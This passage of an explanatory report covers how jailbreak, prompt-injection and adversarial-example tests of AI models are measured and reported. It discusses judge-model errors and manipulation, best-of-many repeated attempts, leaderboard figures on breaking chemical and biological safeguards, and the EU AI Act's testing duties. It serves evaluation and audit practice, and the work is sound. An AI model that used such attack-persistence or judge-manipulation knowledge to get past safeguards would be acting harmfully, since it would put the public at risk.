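Without human labels, though, we can't tell which of the five was closest to the truth. A judge can make different errors on different models' answers, so the panel's errors may distort the gaps between models, contrary to Franco's argument that the gaps stay intact because the same panel judged every model. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models both give harmful answers half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%. On the second model, the judge catches more of the harmful answers but also raises more false alarms. They also cite a study where this kind of problem occurred in practice. Two judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe ways of answering for a harmful one, an error that was rare with other models.

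Attackers can also target the judge. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tested language-model judges against attempts to manipulate their verdicts and found them vulnerable. Their vulnerability depended heavily on the judge model and the wording of its instructions, so a test report should state both.

### Can success rates be compared across studies?

*Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) notes that studies can define attack success rate differently. Chouldechova and colleagues show how much this can matter, using a published comparison on Llama 2 13B in which a new attack had a success rate of 89% and an established one, GCG, had 31%. The new attack collected 392 responses to each request, eight from each of 49 settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. GCG got a single response. If each response had a 1% chance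 of success, at least one of 392 would succeed about 98% of the time. The new attack may still be better, but this comparison can't establish that.

Plain repetition can appear to work about as well as a sophisticated attack. Chouldechova and colleagues got an 83% success rate on Llama 2 7B by asking it the same questions 50 times. Chu and colleagues had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on that model, and most of the other methods scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so their figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, a new attack that uses many tries should at least succeed more often than the same number of tries with the unaltered request.

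The requests may not measure what the study claims. Some of the 160 "harmful" requests were ordinary questions, such as how adult websites charge their customers. The ten requests on political activities were supposed to violate OpenAI's rules, but Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one clearly did, seven were borderline and two were harmless. A model gets a worse safety score for answering such questions, even though answering them is sensible.

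Two success rates are comparable only if the studies used equivalent requests, the same number of tries and the same rule for counting a success. The judge's error rates must also be similar on both sets of responses. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many papers don't define their success rate clearly and that the published code often leaves out the calculation. They recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each model and each attack. A flawed comparison often can't be fixed afterwards, because that requires a detailed record of every response.

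### Public and private prompts

A public prompt can end up in a model's training data, along with discussion of why models should refuse it. The model may then refuse that prompt but still answer the same request when it is worded differently. Its score improves, but an attacker who writes new prompts is as likely to succeed as before. Testers can check for this by writing new versions of the same requests and seeing whether the attack success rate rises.

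Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness* leaderboard was a careful example of a fixed list. Ten full-time testers wrote 1,000 prompts, 91.5% of them from scratch and without targeting a particular model. Someone who had seen no model responses selected the prompts. Each prompt was a single message with no follow-up, and the leaderboard ranked models by the number of seriously harmful responses they gave. The testers had practiced mostly on three models, Llama 2 13B, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. Scale AI acknowledged that this could bias the results in favor of those models if they had been trained on earlier attacks, or against them if the testers had learned their weaknesses. It marked the leaderboard as deprecated in January 2025.

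Gray Swan keeps its tracker's test items private so that they stay out of training data, and it collects new attacks through public contests with prizes. In early December 2026 the tracker had 17 benchmarks and 78 model reports. Two of the benchmarks measure how well safeguards hold when an attacker wants help with chemical or biological weapons, and each covers 54 models. The results below are for the three newest models listed with both benchmarks, all from November 2026, and show the percentage chance that a single attempt breaks the safeguards.

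| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7 | 6.2 |

A success rate "within one attempt" does not account for attackers who keep trying. If GPT-6.2 Astra's 1.4% applied equally and independently to every attempt, an attacker would have about a 51% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. The real figure could be much lower if the successes come from a few weak spots, or higher if attackers learn as they go. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, based on reporting by TechCrunch, states that the tracker also found that chemical and biological safeguards weaken under sustained pressure. Similarly, Gray Swan's chief executive told Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, that the most robust models in the company's first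 contest, in 2024, took many hours of attempts to break, but skilled participants could usually do it within about a day. He added that models have become substantially more robust since then.

Figures can measure different things even when they come from the same tracker. For prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, iAfrica gives the rate at which at least one of 15 attacks succeeds. These rates range from 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Argon's rate looks the same as GPT-6.2 Sol's 2.3% on the chemical benchmark, but it would correspond to about 0.16% per attack if every attack had an equal and independent chance of success.

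When test prompts are private, outsiders can't check whether the requests are really harmful or whether the judge was right, so they have to trust the tester. Gray Swan sells testing to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose models it also rates, although it says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. Private prompts also don't stay private indefinitely, because when a tester sends one to a model that runs on the developer's own servers, the developer receives a copy.

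Some testers are moving away from success rates. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak a model reliably. Under identical conditions, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each jailbroken for less than $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. The estimate accounts for an attacker's persistence, but it is an upper limit, since someone else may find a cheaper way. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has drafted a scale that rates individual jailbreaks by how much they let an attacker do and how easy they are to find and use. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the group is taking comments on version 1.0 until 21 December and advises against relying on it before then.

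## What standards and laws ask of attack tests

The European Union's AI Act requires some developers to protect their systems against adversarial examples, but it doesn't specify an attack, a perturbation budget or a pass mark. Guidance from NIST, ISO and OWASP is voluntary. It helps testers plan and describe a test but doesn't set a minimum level of robustness.

### Article 15 and high-risk systems

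The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets its strictest technical rules for high-risk systems. These are mainly systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and safety components of products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their life.

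Machine learning researchers use "robustness" for resistance to adversarial examples, but Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers these under cybersecurity. Its paragraph on robustness is about errors, faults and inconsistencies. An engineer and a lawyer may therefore understand different things when an auditor writes that a system is "robust". In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte and colleagues try to connect the legal and technical terms, and also find shortcomings in the provisions.

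The cybersecurity paragraph calls for measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks, including adversarial examples, "where appropriate". A developer could rely partly on a detector or on human review, so a system with low measured robust accuracy could still comply. High measured robust accuracy doesn't guarantee compliance. The paragraph defines adversarial examples as inputs designed to cause a mistake and doesn't limit the size of the change, so the developer has to choose the threat model. It also describes the attackers as "unauthorised third parties", which fits a stranger who puts a sticker on a road sign better than a paying customer who jailbreaks a chatbot.

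Article 15 of the Act only requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, but Article 9 requires developers to test high-risk systems before sale, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the level of robustness and cybersecurity the system was tested for, and Annex IV requires dated and signed test reports.

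Whether a test can confirm that a model meets a robustness threshold depends on how the threshold is worded. Suppose a developer promises a true robust accuracy of at least 60%. An attack test that leaves 55% of the test images correctly classified refutes the promise for that test set, but a result of 70% doesn't confirm it, because true robust accuracy could still be 50%. Only certified accuracy of 60% or more could confirm it. If the developer instead promises "at least 60% under AutoAttack with default settings", a test can confirm it, but the promise covers only that attack with those settings.

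Developers will often run these tests themselves, because among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems currently involve an outside assessment body. Developers who test their own defenses have often overestimated them, so it matters how precisely the standards describe the test.

### New dates and late standards

Article 15 was due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier and postponed the high-risk rules, including Article 15, to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because of Annex I.

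Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, and developers can keep selling new units of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. The exemption could discourage developers from fixing weaknesses in old systems, because they might then have to meet all the new requirements. The regulation doesn't specify whether adversarial training of an existing network would count as a significant change.

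The delay happened mainly because the harmonized standards weren't ready. These are technical standards that European standardization organizations write at the Commission's request. A developer who follows one gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume the system meets the requirements the standard covers. The new dates are fixed, so they will apply even if the standards are late again. The regulation also requires the Commission to request further standards that would help manufacturers comply with the AI Act and product safety law together.

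Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid an outside assessment by applying harmonized standards. The manufacturer of a high-risk AI system can do this only if harmonized standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, also cover all of the Act's technical requirements, including Article 15. The standards are still missing, so this option is unavailable until they or the substitute specifications exist.

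A harmonized standard could also give a passed test more legal weight than its value as evidence justifies. If the standard named a fixed list of attacks, developers would have a strong incentive to tune their systems to that list, and updating it could take years. A safer standard would require a minimum set of attacks, an adaptive attack, and evidence that the attacks were strong enough.

How Article 15 applies will depend on the product. The European Union moved AI in machinery to a separate law, and the Commission must add corresponding requirements to that law by August 2028. By August 2027, the Commission must also specify where other product laws already give equal protection, so that parts of Articles 9 to 15 need not apply.

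A high-risk system can also comply through the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of products with digital elements. If the system falls within that law's scope and meets its conditions, it counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, as far as the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers them. The 2026 regulation copied this rule from the Cyber Resilience Act into the AI Act to make it easier to find. An auditor should still ask which attacks the manufacturer tried, because legal compliance doesn't show how hard anyone searched for adversarial examples.

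### Article 55 and general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as large language models. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, these rules began to apply on 2 August 2025.

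Unlike Article 15, Article 55 explicitly requires attack tests. Its text, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, requires developers to evaluate their models with standardized protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing" to identify and reduce systemic risks. It sets no maximum attack success rate, so a developer can't meet the duty just by reporting a low one. Developers also have a separate duty to assess and mitigate the risks, whatever the test finds.

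It is hard for a single test to be both "standardized" and "state of the art". A fixed prompt collection makes models easier to compare, but it soon falls behind what attackers can do. Franco's adaptive attacks succeeded far more often than the fixed ones, so a fixed collection alone doesn't reflect the state of the art. A developer could use a fixed collection for comparison and add attacks that adapt to the model's replies.

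Following a harmonized standard gives developers a presumption of conformity. They may also rely on a code of practice that the Commission has assessed as adequate, but under the 2026 regulation, codes do not give this presumption. Article 55 requires developers who follow neither an approved code nor a harmonized standard to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance".

### A ban that depends on jailbreaks

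The 2026 regulation also added a rule that comes closer to requiring a result. From 2 December 2026, the AI Act bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban can cover an ordinary image generator if both such output is "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" without significant technical changes and the developer has not added reasonable and adequate safeguards.

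According to the regulation's introduction, adequate safeguards must match the state of the art and prevent such output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, even when users try to get around them in foreseeable ways. Known jailbreaks are therefore an obvious part of any test. But the regulation sets no success rate or number of attempts, so it is unclear whether a prompt that works once in 1,000 tries produces a "reproducible" outcome.

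The developer also has to correct misuse that people observe or report after release, so passing a test beforehand is not enough. Testing for child sexual abuse material raises a legal problem because a successful attack produces illegal content. The regulation's introduction lists red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, among the activities that can be legitimate where national law provides a defense.

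### Voluntary guidance from NIST, ISO and OWASP

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the current edition of its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2), in 2025. Talluri calls it the authoritative taxonomy of attacks and mitigations. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, among other things, which gives auditors a common vocabulary for threat models. NIST notes that researchers have repeatedly tested defenses against weak attacks, and that stronger attacks then broke those defenses. It recommends testing against strong adaptive attacks, so passing a fixed set of attacks would not be enough to meet its advice. It also warns that the defenses that have held up best tend to lower accuracy or need a lot of computation. None of this guidance is binding.

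ISO/IEC 24029 is an international series on assessing the robustness of neural networks. Its first part, a technical report from 2021, distinguishes statistical methods, such as measuring accuracy on a test set; formal methods, such as proving a certificate; and empirical methods, such as trying a system out in the field. The second part, from 2023, covers the use of formal methods. These distinctions help auditors see what kind of evidence supports a claim. An attack test doesn't fit into just one category, since it has both sampling error and search error. The series lets its users decide what level of robustness to require. Following it doesn't by itself give a presumption of conformity under the AI Act, because the only standards that do are harmonized ones that the EU has published in its Official Journal.

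OWASP, a software security non-profit, released its *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* on 20 October 2026. The manual covers models, applications and AI agents, and divides the work into eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. Most of these phases have no counterpart in a benchmark like HarmBench, which only measures how often attacks succeed. OWASP stresses reproducible findings and measurable outcomes. For a language model with random output, a reproducible finding should include the number of attempts as well as the prompt, because a jailbreak that works 5% of the time has about a 60% chance of failing ten independent tries in a row.

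### Rewriting an audit sentence

Suppose an audit report on a traffic-sign classifier states, "The model is robust to adversarial attacks." No attack test can support that sentence, because it covers every attack and every kind of change. Here is a version that a test could support, with invented numbers:

> On 14 September 2026, the auditor attacked version 2.3 of the sign classifier with the standard version of AutoAttack, using the inventors' code, default settings and full access to the model's parameters and gradients. Any wrong label counted as a successful attack, and each colour value could change by at most 4/255. Of 2,000 images drawn at random from the operator's archive, the classifier labelled 1,882 correctly before the attacks and 1,240 after them. Measured robust accuracy was 62.0%, with a 95% sampling interval from 59.9% to 64.1%. True robust accuracy may be lower. The test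 did not cover stickers, rotations or other changes outside the 4/255 limit.

Each detail rules out a misunderstanding that earlier results show to be a real possibility:

| Detail | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Model version | Two TRADES runs that differed only in their random seed scored 20.27% and 10.42% under AutoAttack |
| Threat model | Gowal and colleagues' network scored 66.7% under one norm and 7.8% under another |
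| Attacks and settings | A distilled network scored 99% under Auto-PGD with one loss and 0% with another |
| Number of inputs | With 50 images instead of 2,000, the interval would extend about 13 points either way instead of 2 |
| Date | Readers can't tell which attacks existed at the time |

The claim should also state where the attack code came from. Cinà and colleagues warn against using off-the-shelf attacks without validating them when the results are used for regulatory purposes. The auditor could add the result of a planted-example test, for instance that the attack found the planted example on 98% of images and random guessing found it on 3%.

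The auditor can say with 97.5% confidence that true robust accuracy on similar images is below 64.1%, the upper end of the sampling interval. The lower end is a lower bound only on accuracy under the tested attacks.

The rewritten claim doesn't settle whether 62% is an "appropriate" level under Article 15. That depends on what happens when the classifier misreads a sign, how easily someone could alter its images, and what other safeguards the vehicle has. Software such as Auto-ART can match test results to provisions of the AI Act, but someone still has to judge whether the level is appropriate.

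A claim about a chatbot needs some different details. Suppose an auditor draws 300 harmful requests at random from a much larger private list and sends each one 20 times. A judge model flags 41 of the 6,000 responses. People read all 41 and confirm that nine, from four different requests, are harmful. The auditor can report that at least four of the 300 requests, or 1.3%, got a harmful answer within 20 attempts, with a 95% sampling interval from about 0.4% to 3.4%. Four is a minimum because nobody read the other 5,959 responses. The report should also specify the judge model and its instructions, the chatbot's randomness setting, and any filters that were running, since changing any of these could change the result.
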